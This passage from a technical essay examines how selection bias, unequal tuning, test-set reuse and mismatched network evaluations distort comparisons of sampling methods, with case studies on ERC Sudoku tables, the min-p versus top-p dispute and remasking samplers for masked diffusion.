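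*Valuing Winners* (2026) finds the same pattern in simulations of randomized experiments where the analyst picks the treatment with the best result. The bias is largest when treatments are nearly tied, samples are small and outcomes are noisy, and it fades as one treatment becomes clearly better. Some of the corrections it tests overcorrect near-ties, which makes the bias negative, so subtracting a standard correction from both samplers' scores would not necessarily make the comparison fair.

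Selection bias is also larger when scores are noisier. In the table above, sampler A gets one seed per setting and B gets the average of three. If all of each setting's own noise comes from seeds, A's bias is 0.37 points larger, so A gains an advantage from being measured less carefully. Cawley and Talbot saw a similar effect when they tuned kernel ridge regression on a varying number of random splits. With five splits or fewer, the tuning was so unreliable that the classifier did badly in a fair test, but the results obtained with the shortcut didn't show this weakness.

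Comparisons of samplers can also use unequal samples. Gourevitch and colleagues compare a new sampler, ERF, with the standard one on unconditional text. They generate 480 texts per point for ERF and 960 for the standard sampler. If the texts are independent, the noise from ERF's own samples would be about 40% larger than the standard sampler's. This doesn't distort their figure, because it plots all 16 temperatures without selecting a best one, but a table of best scores from such samples could favour the new sampler.

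Finally, the two methods may have used different data to choose a setting. Zhang and Zhao's program reported its best test score, while its two rivals chose their models on training data and used the test set only once. When Zhang and Zhao later scored the same searches both ways on 104 datasets, the program won 37.5% of them with models chosen on test data and 32.7% with models chosen on validation data. This 4.8-point difference explains only a small part of the program's original lead, most of which came from extra computing time. But a bias of a fraction of an accuracy point could change the win rate that much because many datasets were nearly tied. In the original comparison, the program's median lead over its better rival on classification was 0.10 points.

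Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper carries the same risk. A new method tuned on test data has an unfair advantage over a baseline tuned on validation data. If the published score is instead the best of a sweep on test data, a carefully tuned new method can score lower even though it is better. In the experiments of Fregonara and colleagues, 18 of 40 models scored above a better model when only one side was tuned on test data, compared with 2 of 40 when both were. Copied scores may also come from different test items, in which case the noise from the choice of items no longer cancels in the comparison. For a method that solves 30% of GSM8K, the difference between its accuracy on the first 1,024 questions and on all 1,319 has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

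### The Sudoku tables

Gourevitch and colleagues provide a good real example because they print the winning setting in every cell. Their new training method, ERC, turns a slow "teacher" network into a "student" that needs few steps. They compare it with the teacher and with other methods of the same kind: SDTT, D-MMD and iDLM for masked diffusion, and D-MMD and DCD for uniform diffusion. With three levels of difficulty and seven budgets, the comparison has 105 cells for masked diffusion and 84 for uniform. Each entry is one of the "descriptive maxima" described earlier, the best two-seed average among 16 settings that span eight temperatures from 0.1 to 1.1.

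Some differences between rows are tiny. On medium puzzles at 1 NFE with masked diffusion, iDLM scores 41.58%, which is in bold, and ERC scores 41.43%. On hard puzzles at 16 NFE, the teacher scores 47.88% and ERC scores 47.75%. For accuracies in this range, the standard error on 2,000 puzzles is 1.1 points, and a second seed can lower it to 0.8 at best.

That slightly overstates the uncertainty, since both methods faced the same puzzles. Two seeds on 2,000 puzzles make 4,000 attempts, so iDLM's lead is six attempts and the teacher's is five. If one network succeeds and the other fails on $D$ attempts, chance alone produces a difference of about $\sqrt{D}$. For a lead of six to amount to two standard errors, the networks could disagree on no more than nine of the 4,000 attempts. Two separately trained networks surely disagree far more often, so neither bold entry shows which method is better.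 If they disagree on 10% of attempts, the standard error is 20 attempts, or half a percentage point, even before any allowance for selection.

The winning temperatures give some idea of how flat the responses are. The lowest temperature, 0.1, wins at least 58 of the 105 masked cells and 28 of the 84 uniform ones. If the eight temperatures were tied, it would win about one cell in eight. For masked diffusion, then, a low temperature seems to help, and the true optimum may even lie below the grid. (In the paper's GSM8K experiment exact ties go to the lower temperature. If the Sudoku tables follow that rule, some of these wins are ties.)

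In masked diffusion, the teacher's best temperature is 0.1 in at least 17 of 21 cells, compared with at most 10 for ERC and at most 6 for D-MMD. In the remaining cells, the best temperatures for ERC and D-MMD range up to 1.1. This suggests that the teacher does best at low temperatures more consistently, while temperature affects ERC and D-MMD less. If so, selection raises the teacher's scores least, and a grid reaching below 0.1 might help the teacher most. The evidence is only suggestive, because neighbouring cells share puzzles and networks.

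For uniform diffusion at 8 NFE and above, temperature seems to make little difference to the scores of any of the four methods. The lowest temperature gives the best score in 9 of those 48 cells and the highest in 8, where chance would give 6 each. Refresh sampling beats bridge sampling in all 48, so each cell is closer to a best of eight than a best of sixteen. If each setting's score has 0.3 points of noise of its own, picking the best of eight tied temperatures would add about 0.4 points. ERC has the highest score in 7 of the 12 columns, always by less than half a point. But because all four methods seem to respond to temperature in the same way, most of the selection bias should cancel between them. The defence that every method was treated equally therefore works well in this part of the table, and the remaining problem is ordinary noise.

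Over both tables, ERC has the best score in 28 of 42 columns, and in 16 of the 18 columns at 2, 4 and 8 NFE. The paper fairly describes these as "modest but consistent gains". ERC's largest lead over the runner-up is 1.75 points, on medium puzzles at 4 NFE with masked diffusion. That is 70 attempts, too many to attribute to chance in a single cell if the networks disagree on a tenth of all attempts. The most natural reading is that ERC has a small real advantage at these budgets, but the choice of checkpoint, the saved state of the network, may also have contributed. The ERC checkpoint was selected by its results at 8 NFE, and the paper describes no such selection for the other methods. This extra selection would help ERC most around the budgets where it leads.

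Selection can't explain SDTT's weak results. On medium puzzles at 8 NFE, it solves 55.2%, while the other four rows lie between 76.7% and 78.6%. Choosing among 16 settings could not plausibly produce a gap of over 20 points on 2,000 puzzles.

### The GSM8K curves

For school mathematics, the same paper uses per-curve selection, again choosing the temperature on the same questions used for the plotted scores. A method therefore can't use a different lucky temperature at each of the six budgets, from 2 to 64 NFE.

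The number of candidates is less even than in the Sudoku tables, though. ERC compares the student's predictions at two moments of the same generation process, and the time between them, $\delta$, is a hyperparameter of training. The authors tried four values, from 1/64 to 1/8, and used the same selection to pick one for each type of diffusion:

| Type of diffusion | Choices when sampling | Candidates per rival | Candidates for ERC |
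|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 2 samplers × 8 temperatures | 16 | 64 |
| Uniform | 2 samplers × 8 temperatures × 2 places to apply the temperature | 30 | 120 |

(The uniform count is 30 instead of 32 because at temperature 1 it makes no difference where the temperature is applied.)

If all the candidates were equally good, ERC would beat any one rival 80% of the time and would come first among all five methods half the time, instead of a fifth. The effect on its score is much smaller. Going from 16 candidates to 64 raises the expected maximum by 0.58 standard deviations, and going from 30 to 120 raises it by 0.53. Even if each candidate's six-budget average had noise of its own with a standard deviation of half a point, the increase would be about 0.3 points. Scores of one network at different temperatures also tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the effect of the extra candidates.

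ERC has a second advantage that doesn't depend on luck. Each value of $\delta$ requires training another network, so ERC had four students to choose from and each rival had one. Some values of $\delta$ may really be better than others. The selected value was the smallest tested for masked diffusion and the largest for uniform, so the best value may lie outside the range in both cases. An improvement from a better $\delta$ would hold up on new questions and benefit users of ERC, but it would partly reflect how much tuning ERC received.

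The authors reimplemented all the rival methods, started every student from the same teacher, and gave each 50 GPU-hours on this task, with the same batch size and the same sweep of sampling settings. But they report no sweep of training settings for the rivals. They also switched off the top-p truncation that D-MMD normally uses, so that every method would learn from the same teacher distribution. This makes the comparison a cleaner test of the training objectives, but less informative about how well D-MMD can perform.

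None of this comes close to explaining the headline result, in which ERC with uniform diffusion doubles the accuracy of its strongest rival at 2 and 4 NFE. To see why, suppose ERC were no better than that rival and both had a true accuracy of $b$. Even the generous bound from the previous section, with 120 candidates and no shared noise at all, limits the expected bias to

$$3.09\sqrt{\frac{b(1-b)}{1024}}.$$

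To explain a doubling of accuracy, the selection bias would have to be as large as the rival's accuracy $b$, which is possible only if $b$ is below about 1%, or about ten questions. If the rival solves 10% of the questions, the bias is at most 2.9 points, far short of the 10 needed. The doubling could still have other causes, such as the extra tuning of $\delta$, a reimplementation that lowered the rival's accuracy, or luck in training, since the figure shows one training run per method.

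ERC only roughly matches the second-best rival on masked diffusion, even though it had four times as many candidates to select from. Selection makes this result more credible, because any bias it introduced should have favoured ERC.

The comparison on general web text plots perplexity against entropy for every temperature instead of choosing one. ERC with uniform diffusion has lower perplexity at equal entropy along the whole curve. Although $\delta$ was again chosen from four values using the evaluation results, the choice of temperature cannot explain a lead along the whole curve.

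A trained network can be selected without using the data behind the reported score. *Train the Sampler You Run* (2026), which also studies masked text models with few steps, saves each network after a quarter, half, three quarters and all of its training. It then picks one of the four on a development split, using different random seeds from the final evaluation. In three training runs of a method called SDTT-8, it picked the network saved after all, a quarter and half of the training, respectively. For a second method, Alpha-2, it picked half, a quarter and a quarter. One would expect near-ties to produce such unstable choices. Because the choice was made on other samples, the luck that helped a network win does not carry over to its reported score.

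### Curves that no single setting achieves

A row of per-cell winners looks like the performance curve of one sampler, but there may be no setting that produces it. Let $s_{kj}$ be the score of setting $k$ at budget $j$, with $J$ budgets in all. Then

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\max_k s_{kj} \;\ge\; \max_k \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} s_{kj}.$$

The left side is the average of the per-cell row, and the right side is the average of the best single setting. They are equal only if one setting is best, or tied for best, at every budget. In the invented 500-puzzle example, sampler B's per-cell row averages 53.9, but its best single temperature averages 52.9. For sampler A, the two averages are 53.3 and 53.0. B leads in the per-cell table only because the temperature can change with the budget. When each sampler keeps one temperature throughout, A is slightly ahead.

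The inequality holds even without noise. If the best temperature really changes with the budget, and users can retune for theirs, the per-cell row fairly describes the scores they can get. If the changes are mostly luck, nobody can reproduce those scores. The row alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but the settings that Gourevitch and colleagues print beside their scores help, because a steady drift in temperature is more believable than a series of jumps.

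Per-cell selection can also hide a real difference. Suppose sampler A solves 50% of the puzzles at each of three budgets with one fixed setting. Sampler B also reaches 50% at each budget, but it needs a different setting each time and solves only 40% with the other two. The per-cell table shows a tie. With one setting per curve, A averages 50% and B averages 43.3%, which is what users would get without retuning for each budget. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) similarly argued that, among algorithms that train neural networks, one that gives good-enough results without much tuning may be more attractive in practice than one that does better only after a long search.

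Selection bias can hide a real difference between methods as well as create a false one. Suppose the peaked sampler from the earlier example truly solves 50.9% of the puzzles at its one good temperature, while the flat sampler truly solves 50% at every temperature. Selection bias adds 0.88 points to the flat sampler's score, so both methods are reported at 50.9% even though the peaked sampler is better.

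Using one setting for all budgets can also distort a comparison. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026) compares ways of predicting how molecules fit together. Its baseline, a diffusion model called Boltz-1x, normally takes 200 steps with a step scale of 1.638. At 2 steps, this default makes the sampler diverge, and it scores 0.0% on every metric. Lowering the scale to 1.0 makes it stable again, and the paper uses this tuned version as its baseline. A comparison at the default would have shown an enormous gap that changing the step scale removes. A researcher can avoid both problems by fixing a rule that ties the setting to the number of steps and counting the whole rule as one setting.

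## Giving each method the same number of tries: the min-p dispute

A larger grid gives a method more chances of a high score, so one remedy is to let every method try the same number of settings. A dispute over min-p, a rule for shortening a language model's list of candidate tokens, led to a large test of this remedy on samplers. In the paper that introduced it, min-p looked clearly better than older samplers. When critics gave each sampler the same number of tries on school mathematics, most of the difference disappeared.

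### How min-p differs from top-p

Min-p's threshold moves with the probability of the likeliest token, while top-p's cut-off applies to a running total. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the five likeliest tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Suppose also that 700 unlikely tokens share the remaining 7% equally. Raising the temperature then affects the two rules very differently:

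| Temperature | Likeliest token | All 700 unlikely tokens | Top-p 0.9 keeps | Min-p 0.1 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 0.001% | 1 token | 1 token |
| 1 | 80.0% | 7.0% | 3 tokens | 1 token |
| 2 | 10.4% | 81.6% | 620 tokens | 5 tokens |

At temperature 2, the unlikely tokens together hold most of the probability, and top-p must include 615 of them to reach 90%. Min-p's threshold falls from 8% to 1.04%, so it includes the five sensible tokens and still excludes the rest. At temperature 0.5 the two rules keep the same tokens, and at temperature 0 every sampler picks the most likely token.

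In this example, min-p at 0.1 is also stricter than top-p at 0.9. The same is true of the paper's example of a story in which many different words could come next. In that story, at temperature 3, min-p keeps tokens that hold about 64% of the probability, and top-p keeps tokens that hold 91%. Comparing these settings at equal temperature therefore tests strict against loose truncation, as well as one rule against the other. In the table's last row, top-p with a cut-off of 0.18 would keep the same five tokens as min-p. The argument for min-p is that one base value suits many contexts, whereas a top-p cut-off of 0.18 would be too strict wherever many words fit equally well.

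### The original comparison

Nguyen and colleagues presented min-p in 2025 as an oral paper at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They claimed it improves the quality and diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. Their evidence came from GSM8K, from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from creative writing judged by a language model and by human readers.

Their main tables compare samplers at fixed temperatures, mostly with common default values for min-p (0.05 or 0.1) and top-p (0.9 or 0.95). For top-k, they tried six values, found that the best one changed with the temperature, and used a value from another paper. But they also write that the main tables show the settings "which lead to the best overall results for each method". They therefore chose the settings partly by following defaults and partly by selecting on the reported scores.

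The appendix has enough GSM8K results to compare the samplers at their best temperatures instead. The table gives the highest accuracy for each sampler, with the temperature in brackets:

| Model | No truncation | Top-p (0.9 or 0.95) | Min-p (0.05 or 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 39.35 (0) | 40.03 (0.1) | 40.33 (0.2) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46.55 (0) | 46.55 (0) | 46.55 (0) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.10 (0.3) | 77.63 (0.5) | 77.18 (0.3) |
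| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.91 (0) | 84.91 (0) | 85.06 (0.3) |

Top-p and min-p are never more than half a point apart, and each score has a standard error of about 1 to 1.4 points. At temperature 1.5, however, Llama 3.1 8B solves 67% of the questions with min-p at 0.05 and 48% with top-p at 0.9.

### Best of N on GSM8K

The re-examination began with a doctoral student who spent three months trying to improve on min-p. As Schaeffer (2026) recounts in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, the student found that almost any sampler could look like the best if nobody controlled for tuning. In June 2025 Schaeffer and colleagues published a much larger sweep on GSM8K. They tested nine models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned form, with four samplers: top-k, top-p, min-p and "basic" sampling, which doesn't truncate. They used 31 temperatures, six values for each truncating sampler's threshold,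 and three seeds. The sweep took about 6,000 hours on A100 GPUs.

A truncating sampler has 186 settings in such a grid and basic sampling has only 31, so comparing the best score of each would repeat the original problem. The critics instead simulated a search with a limited number of tries. For each model and sampler, they

1. averaged each setting's score over the three seeds,
2. drew $N$ settings at random and noted the highest score among them,
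3. repeated the draw 150 times and averaged the 150 highest scores, and
4. did this for values of $N$ from 1 to 100.

They then compared the samplers at equal $N$. The sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and top-p did better for the other three.

A second analysis subtracted the highest best-of-$N$ score among the three older samplers from min-p's best-of-$N$ score. This comparison favors the older samplers, because they get three searches of $N$ tries and min-p gets one. If all four were equally good, min-p would tend to score slightly below the best of the other three. The first analysis is therefore stronger evidence than the second that min-p had no consistent lead.

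The min-p authors objected that Schaeffer and colleagues had used the prompt format for Llama models on all the models. The critics had copied it from the min-p authors' replication notebook, which the min-p authors then corrected. A rerun with the standard GSM8K format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p now scored higher on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. In the notes to their code, Schaeffer and colleagues report that the evaluation software had a prompt-template error for exactly these two models. They kept the faulty version to avoid changing the software partway through their experiments. They don't say whether the error helped min-p, so the two exceptions are weak evidence either way.

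The near-tie is less surprising than the size of the experiment suggests, because GSM8K questions have one right answer and the appendix results above peak at low temperatures, where the samplers hardly differ. With enough tries, a sweep of any sampler will include a temperature close to zero and reach about the same accuracy. The sweep is good evidence against the claim that models solve more mathematics problems with min-p than with a well-tuned rival, but it can't show whether min-p produces better stories at temperature 1.5.

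### Which scores reached the table

To test creative writing, Nguyen and colleagues generated answers with the language model openchat-3.5. GPT-4 Turbo compared each setting's answers with answers from basic sampling at temperature 1, usually about 700 times per setting. A setting's score is the percentage of comparisons it won. At temperature 1, min-p scored 52.01% and top-p scored 50.07% in the original table.

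Data that the first author had shared publicly showed that each sampler also had another score. According to Schaeffer, the table gave the higher of two scores for min-p, whose other score was 50.14%, and the lower of two for top-p, whose other score was 50.43%. Comparing the higher score of each would have cut min-p's lead from 1.9 points to 1.6, while comparing the two unprinted scores would have put top-p ahead by 0.3. Since each score has a 95% margin of about 3.7 points, none of these gaps is good evidence of a difference. (Schaeffer gives the base value behind 50.14% as 0.01, but the revised min-p paper shows that it was 0.1.)

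The critics also counted the settings in the paper's data and found that min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as basic sampling. The full list in the revised paper shows a similar imbalance, with 13 settings of min-p at a constant temperature, nine of top-p, and two of basic sampling, not counting greedy decoding. Four of the nine top-p settings use a temperature of 1.5, at which top-p produces mostly nonsense, so top-p effectively had only five candidates for the best score.

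The highest score in that list is 56.54%, for min-p at 0.1 and temperature 1.5. When the authors ran the same setting again with another seed, it won 52.86%. The best top-p setting, at temperature 0.8, won 51.29%. Using the repeat instead of the first run cuts min-p's lead from 5.3 points to 1.6, but the main table gives 56.54%. The advantage may not all be luck, since two similar min-p settings at temperature 1.5 each won about 53.4%.

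Another entry in the main table is hard to believe. It lists a 53.18% win rate for basic sampling at temperature 1.5, but the full list has no such run. Top-p at 0.98, which removes some of the nonsense that basic sampling lets through, had a 0% win rate at that temperature.

### Pooling over settings

Averaging over settings avoids selecting a winner, but a bad setting can then decide the result. In the first human study, readers rated stories from one to ten for quality and diversity. The stories came from three temperatures and two levels of truncation, and the study compared min-p with top-p in a single test on all the ratings together.

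Based on the published averages, min-p leads top-p by 0.4 points with loose truncation (top-p at 0.9, min-p at 0.05) and by 3.2 points with strict truncation (top-p at 0.1, min-p at 0.2). The pooled lead is 1.8 points, and about nine tenths of it comes from the strict settings. A user who wants varied stories would not choose top-p at 0.1, because it nearly always takes the most likely token. Its three stories were very similar and scored about 2 out of 10 for diversity.

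The critics tested the loose settings separately, comparing min-p with top-p and basic sampling on quality and diversity at three temperatures, for a total of 12 tests. Min-p was significantly better at the 5% level in five tests, and in one after a correction for the number of tests. Its average was higher in all 12, which hints at a small advantage. But every reader saw the same three stories for each sampler and condition, so one unusually good story could raise every reader's scores.

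### Where the two sides stand

Nguyen and colleagues have since revised their paper but kept their conclusions. They added the missing human ratings for basic sampling, withdrew an inflated count of software projects that use min-p, and changed top-p's score to 50.43%. They argue that fixed temperatures reflect how people use samplers, because users pick a temperature and want to know which sampler works well there. They also cite other developers who reproduced min-p's gains at medium and high temperatures.

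One experiment in the min-p paper already gave both methods the same number of tries, running min-p and top-p with 20 settings each on GSM8K. The model answered each question several times, with the final answer chosen by vote, and the paper plotted accuracy against the diversity of the correct answers. Min-p mostly achieved better combinations of the two. The critics' sweep measured only accuracy, so it does not contradict this result, but it does contradict the paper's broader claim of "superior performance across benchmarks and temperatures".

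Schaeffer replies that min-p's advantage appears only at temperatures no practitioner would choose, because every sampler does better at a lower one. This argument is strong for mathematics, where Llama 3.1 8B scores about 18 points lower at temperature 1.5 than at its best temperature, even with min-p at 0.05. It is weaker for fiction, where a writer may accept some loss of quality in return for variety. Both sides' data support the narrower claim that min-p loses accuracy more slowly than top-p as the temperature rises.

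By April 2026 conferences had rejected the critics' paper several times. The critics had meanwhile added a second example, a sampler called p-less, which has no truncation threshold to tune. In its main results, *p-less Sampling* (2025) ran each rival at one common default, such as 0.9 for top-p and 0.1 for min-p, and scored each method by the area under its curve of accuracy against temperature, from 0.5 to 2. Schaeffer points out that in the paper's own wider sweep, top-p at 0.4 nearly matches p-less on GSM8K with one Llama model (0.264 against 0.267). A strict cut-off protects top-p's accuracy at high temperatures, so the default of 0.9 was a poor choice for this measure.

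### The expected best score as a curve

Best-of-$N$ is a simulated version of a curve that Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Show Your Work*, a paper that later authors usually cite under the name of their co-author Jesse Dodge. The curve shows the score a researcher can expect from the best of $n$ randomly chosen settings. Suppose the researcher has scores for $B$ settings, sorted from lowest to highest as $v_{(1)}, \dots, v_{(B)}$. All $n$ draws come from the lowest $j$ scores with probability $(j/B)^n$, so the expected best score is

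$$\sum_{j=1}^{B} v_{(j)}\left[\left(\frac{j}{B}\right)^n-\left(\frac{j-1}{B}\right)^n\right].$$

The min-p paper's results for Llama 3.1 8B make a convenient example, since each sampler has GSM8K scores at the same ten temperatures from 0 to 5. With five tries, the highest of the ten scores gets a weight of $1-0.9^5 = 0.41$, the second highest gets 0.26, and so on:

| Temperatures tried | Top-p at 0.9 | Min-p at 0.05 | Gap (before rounding) |
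|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6 | 51.8 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 84.7 | 84.9 | 0.1 |

Someone who picks one temperature at random from this list will do much better with min-p, but someone who tries ten has no reason to prefer it because the best scores are tied. A table of best scores would show only the tie, and a table of scores at temperature 1.5 would show only a large gap.

In their own experiments, Card and colleagues found that the winner can change with the number of tries. They tried 50 random settings for each of two text classifiers. Logistic regression, the simpler of the two, had the higher expected score with up to ten tries, and a neural network had the higher score with more. They also used the method in reverse to estimate how much tuning lay behind published results. For one result, they estimated about 18 days of computing on a graphics processor, which the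 original paper had not mentioned.

Their formula has a flaw when the $B$ settings are only a sample from a larger space. It draws with replacement, so some of its $n$ tries are repeats and find nothing new. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is too low on average whenever $n$ is greater than one and the scores vary. Their unbiased version averages the highest score over all sets of $n$ different settings, which gives $v_{(j)}$ the weight

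$$\binom{j-1}{n-1}\bigg/\binom{B}{n}.$$

Suppose five random settings score 40, 50, 52, 55 and 58. For the best of three, the original formula gives 55.6 and the unbiased one 56.5. The error can be large enough to reverse a comparison. In simulations based on real tuning results, Tang and colleagues found that with 25 settings per method the original formula on average ranked the wrong one of two neural networks first for 20 to 25 tries. (For the ten temperatures above the flaw does not arise, because the ten are the whole list from which the user picks.)

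They also tested the bootstrap, which is the usual way to put error bars on such curves and works by drawing new samples from the observed scores. With 50 settings, the 95% intervals for the best of 20 contained the true value only about 70% of the time. No bootstrap sample can contain a better score than the best one observed, so the method underestimates how good the best score from another search could be.

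An unbiased estimate of the best score can still be noisy. The median best score from 16 tries lies at the 96th percentile of single scores, because $0.96^{16}$ is about one half. Of 25 observed scores, only about one will be above that point, so the right end of the curve depends on one or two lucky settings. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) compared the same two neural networks as Tang's group, using two different samples of 25 settings. Whether one network ever overtook the other depended on the sample, and the choice between the two formulas made little difference.

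To solve this, they draw a confidence band around the whole curve. They find upper and lower limits for $F(y)$, the probability that one random setting scores at most $y$. The best of $k$ settings scores at most $y$ with probability $F(y)^k$, so raising both limits to the power $k$ gives limits for the best score. As a rule of thumb, they treat the evidence as strong if the two methods' bands are separate over a substantial part of the curve, fair if each band excludes the other method's estimated curve, and weak if only one does. With 48 settings each and a confidence level of 80%, they found strong evidence that the language model DeBERTaV3 beats its predecessor DeBERTa at every number of tries.

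These bands reflect random variation in which settings the search drew, but not in which questions are in the test set, since every setting answers the same ones. Variation in the questions matters more for samplers, because researchers can often run the entire grid, which leaves no randomness in the choice of settings.

### What an equal number of tries leaves open

Card and colleagues built their curves from validation scores. The critics of min-p instead used the same GSM8K scores to select the best setting and to report its performance, so their curves are also too high. Even at the same $N$, the excess can differ between samplers, because luck helps a sampler with many near-tied settings more than one with a single good setting. Their sweep can rule out a large advantage for min-p at its best settings, but not a difference of a fraction of a point.

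The range of the grid is also a choice, and it can matter more than $N$. In the example with ten temperatures, min-p leads by 5.2 points after one try. If the list stops at temperature 1, five temperatures remain, and min-p leads by only 0.1. A researcher can therefore make min-p look good or useless by extending or shortening the list, even if each method gets the same number of tries. With a large $N$, hopeless settings don't hurt a method's score, but the comparison is less relevant to users who tune very little.

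The range of thresholds raises the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues recommend base values of 0.05 to 0.1 for ordinary use, but their appendix includes much higher ones. On GSM8K with Mistral 7B at temperature 0.7, min-p solves 44.1% of the questions at a base value of 0.7, compared with 35.2% in the main table. A grid that stops at 0.1 would miss this. (The runs may have differed in other ways. At such a high base value min-p usually takes the likeliest token, yet always taking it gives only 39.4% in the same appendix.)

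Samplers also differ in how many parameters the user has to choose. Basic sampling has only a temperature, whereas min-p and top-p have a temperature and a threshold. Suppose that a quarter of each parameter's range contains good values. A random try then succeeds one time in four for basic sampling and one time in sixteen for min-p or top-p. After ten tries, the chance of having found a good setting is 94% for basic sampling but only 48% for the other two. They would each need 45 tries to catch up.

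Whether this handicap is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. A user with time for only ten tries faces the same handicap, so equal $N$ is right for that user. A researcher who wants to know which sampler is better when well tuned should give the sampler with two parameters more tries, but the extra tries again inflate its maximum, which equal $N$ was meant to prevent. The handicap is smaller when the threshold hardly matters, as on GSM8K at low temperatures, because almost any threshold then works well.

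One method can need more computation per try than another. Lourie and colleagues recommend multiplying the number of tries by the average computation per try, so that the curve shows the total a search needs.

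## Matching network evaluations

Samplers also differ in how much computation they use per output. Almost any sampler does better with more passes through the network, so a comparison that gives one sampler ten passes and another four mostly measures the effect of the extra passes. In experiments by Jiao and colleagues, DDIM's FID on CIFAR-10 falls from 66.72 with four passes to 15.67 with ten. Researchers therefore compare scores at an equal number of function evaluations (NFE).

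More passes sometimes worsen FID. On FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, the FID of the stochastic solver SDE-DPMSolver++2 rises from 23.55 with six passes to 31.68 with 15. A user would run this solver with fewer passes, but a table at 15 NFE reports its worst score.

### Counting the passes

For most samplers the count is a simple product:

$$\text{NFE} = \text{steps} \times \text{evaluations per step}.$$

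DDIM needs one network evaluation per step, while Heun's method, a second-order solver, needs two. Heun's method takes a trial step, evaluates the network again at the point it reaches, and then redoes the step using the average of the two directions.

Classifier-free guidance doubles these numbers. Image models use it to follow a prompt or class label more closely. The network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and once without it ($\epsilon_\varnothing$), and the sampler combines the two predictions:

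$$\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing).$$

With $w=1$ this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and a larger $w$ exaggerates the prompt's effect. Each of the two predictions requires one pass through the network.

The count is less regular for the sampler that Schioppa and Salimans (2026), in *Covariance-aware sampling for Diffusion Models*, propose. When a sampler takes few steps, each step is large, and many different cleaner images are compatible with the current noisy one. DDIM relies only on the average prediction. The covariance-aware sampler also estimates how the possible images vary around that average, and adds noise with a similar structure. It gets the estimate from a derivative of the network's prediction, which Schioppa and Salimans count as one extra pass. With guidance, they apply the derivative only to the guided prediction, which saves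 a fourth pass. A budget of 24 passes then buys these numbers of steps:

| Sampler | Passes per step, unguided | Steps | Passes per step, guided | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 1 | 24 | 2 | 12 |
| Covariance-aware | 2 | 12 | 3 | 8 |
| Heun | 2 | 12 | 4 | 6 |

At equal NFE, the covariance-aware sampler takes half as many steps as DDIM without guidance and two thirds as many with guidance. In the guided ImageNet experiments, it has a lower FID than DDIM and Heun until all the methods converge. In the unguided CIFAR-10 experiment, it does worse at the smallest NFEs and overtakes the others only at larger ones. The difference in relative step counts may partly explain these results, although the networks and images also differ.

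A solver's name doesn't always indicate how many network evaluations it needs per step. Schioppa and Salimans count two evaluations per step for the second-order solver DPM-Solver++, or four with guidance. The DPM solvers that Jiao and colleagues test are "multistep" versions, which store predictions from earlier steps and need only one new evaluation per step. UniPC-3 also needs one, even though it predicts and then corrects each step, because the correction uses an evaluation that the next step needs anyway. With guidance, 24 evaluations are enough for 12 steps of a multistep solver, but only six steps of a solver that needs four evaluations per step. A researcher can therefore weaken a baseline by choosing the version that needs more evaluations per step.

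### Nominal steps and actual passes

In discrete diffusion, the number of steps that the user requests can differ greatly from the number of passes. Some samplers for masked diffusion "remask" tokens, which means that they blank out positions they have already filled so that the network can revise them. Shah, Chakraborty and Gupta (2026), in *CaRE*, present an evaluation protocol for these samplers. They tested seven strategies on LLaDA-8B-Base, a masked diffusion language model with eight billion parameters, which had to continue 64-token extracts from web pages by 128 tokens. All the strategies in this table had a nominal budget of 256 steps:

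| Remasking strategy | Actual passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 1.0 |
| Random | 257 | 2.0 |
| High entropy, and three others | 437 | 3.4 |
| Running confidence | 513 | 4.0 |

"None" never remasks, so it fills each of the 128 positions once and finishes after 128 passes. The other strategies keep creating new blanks. "High entropy", for example, remasks the positions where the network's predictions are least certain. With a nominal budget of 128 steps, the range is narrower but still runs from 128 to 257 passes.

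CaRE requires researchers to report actual passes, include "none" as a baseline, use several metrics, control the temperature and give the uncertainty of their results. One of its metrics is MAUVE, which measures how closely the distribution of generated text matches that of human text, with higher scores being better. These are the MAUVE scores at temperature 0 when Shah and colleagues match the number of passes:

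| NFE | None | Random | High entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.601 | 0.574 | 0.589 |
| 256 | 0.645 | 0.598 | 0.583 |
| 512 | 0.671 | 0.612 | 0.557 |

"None" ranks first at every budget. At 128 *nominal* steps, high entropy had scored slightly higher than "none", 0.612 against 0.601. Shah and colleagues conclude that matching computation can reverse a ranking.

This reversal is weak evidence because both gaps are only about 0.01. At 128 nominal steps, scores across three seeds ranged from 0.601 to 0.651 for "none" and from 0.488 to 0.612 for high entropy. "None" was already ahead on average, at 0.632 against 0.561.

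The matched table also has entries for "none" at 256 and 512 NFE, even though, by the paper's explanation, "none" can't use more than 128 passes on this task. Its entries at 128 and 256 NFE are identical to single-seed results at 128 and 256 nominal steps, so the 256 entry probably took only 128 passes too. If so, "none" beat the others at 256 NFE with half the computation, but its apparent improvement from 128 to 256 is probably noise.

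The results at temperature 0.25 are more convincing because unequal computation can't explain the difference in scores. With 256 nominal steps and three seeds, "none" scored 0.948 and high entropy scored 0.652, even though high entropy used more than three times as many passes.

Temperature had a larger effect than most changes of strategy. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased the score of "none" at 64 steps from 0.663 to 0.976. This gain of 0.31 exceeds the gap between "none" and high entropy in nine of the 12 combinations of temperature and step count that Shah and colleagues tested. A comparison that matches passes perfectly could therefore still mislead if the temperature is poorly chosen.

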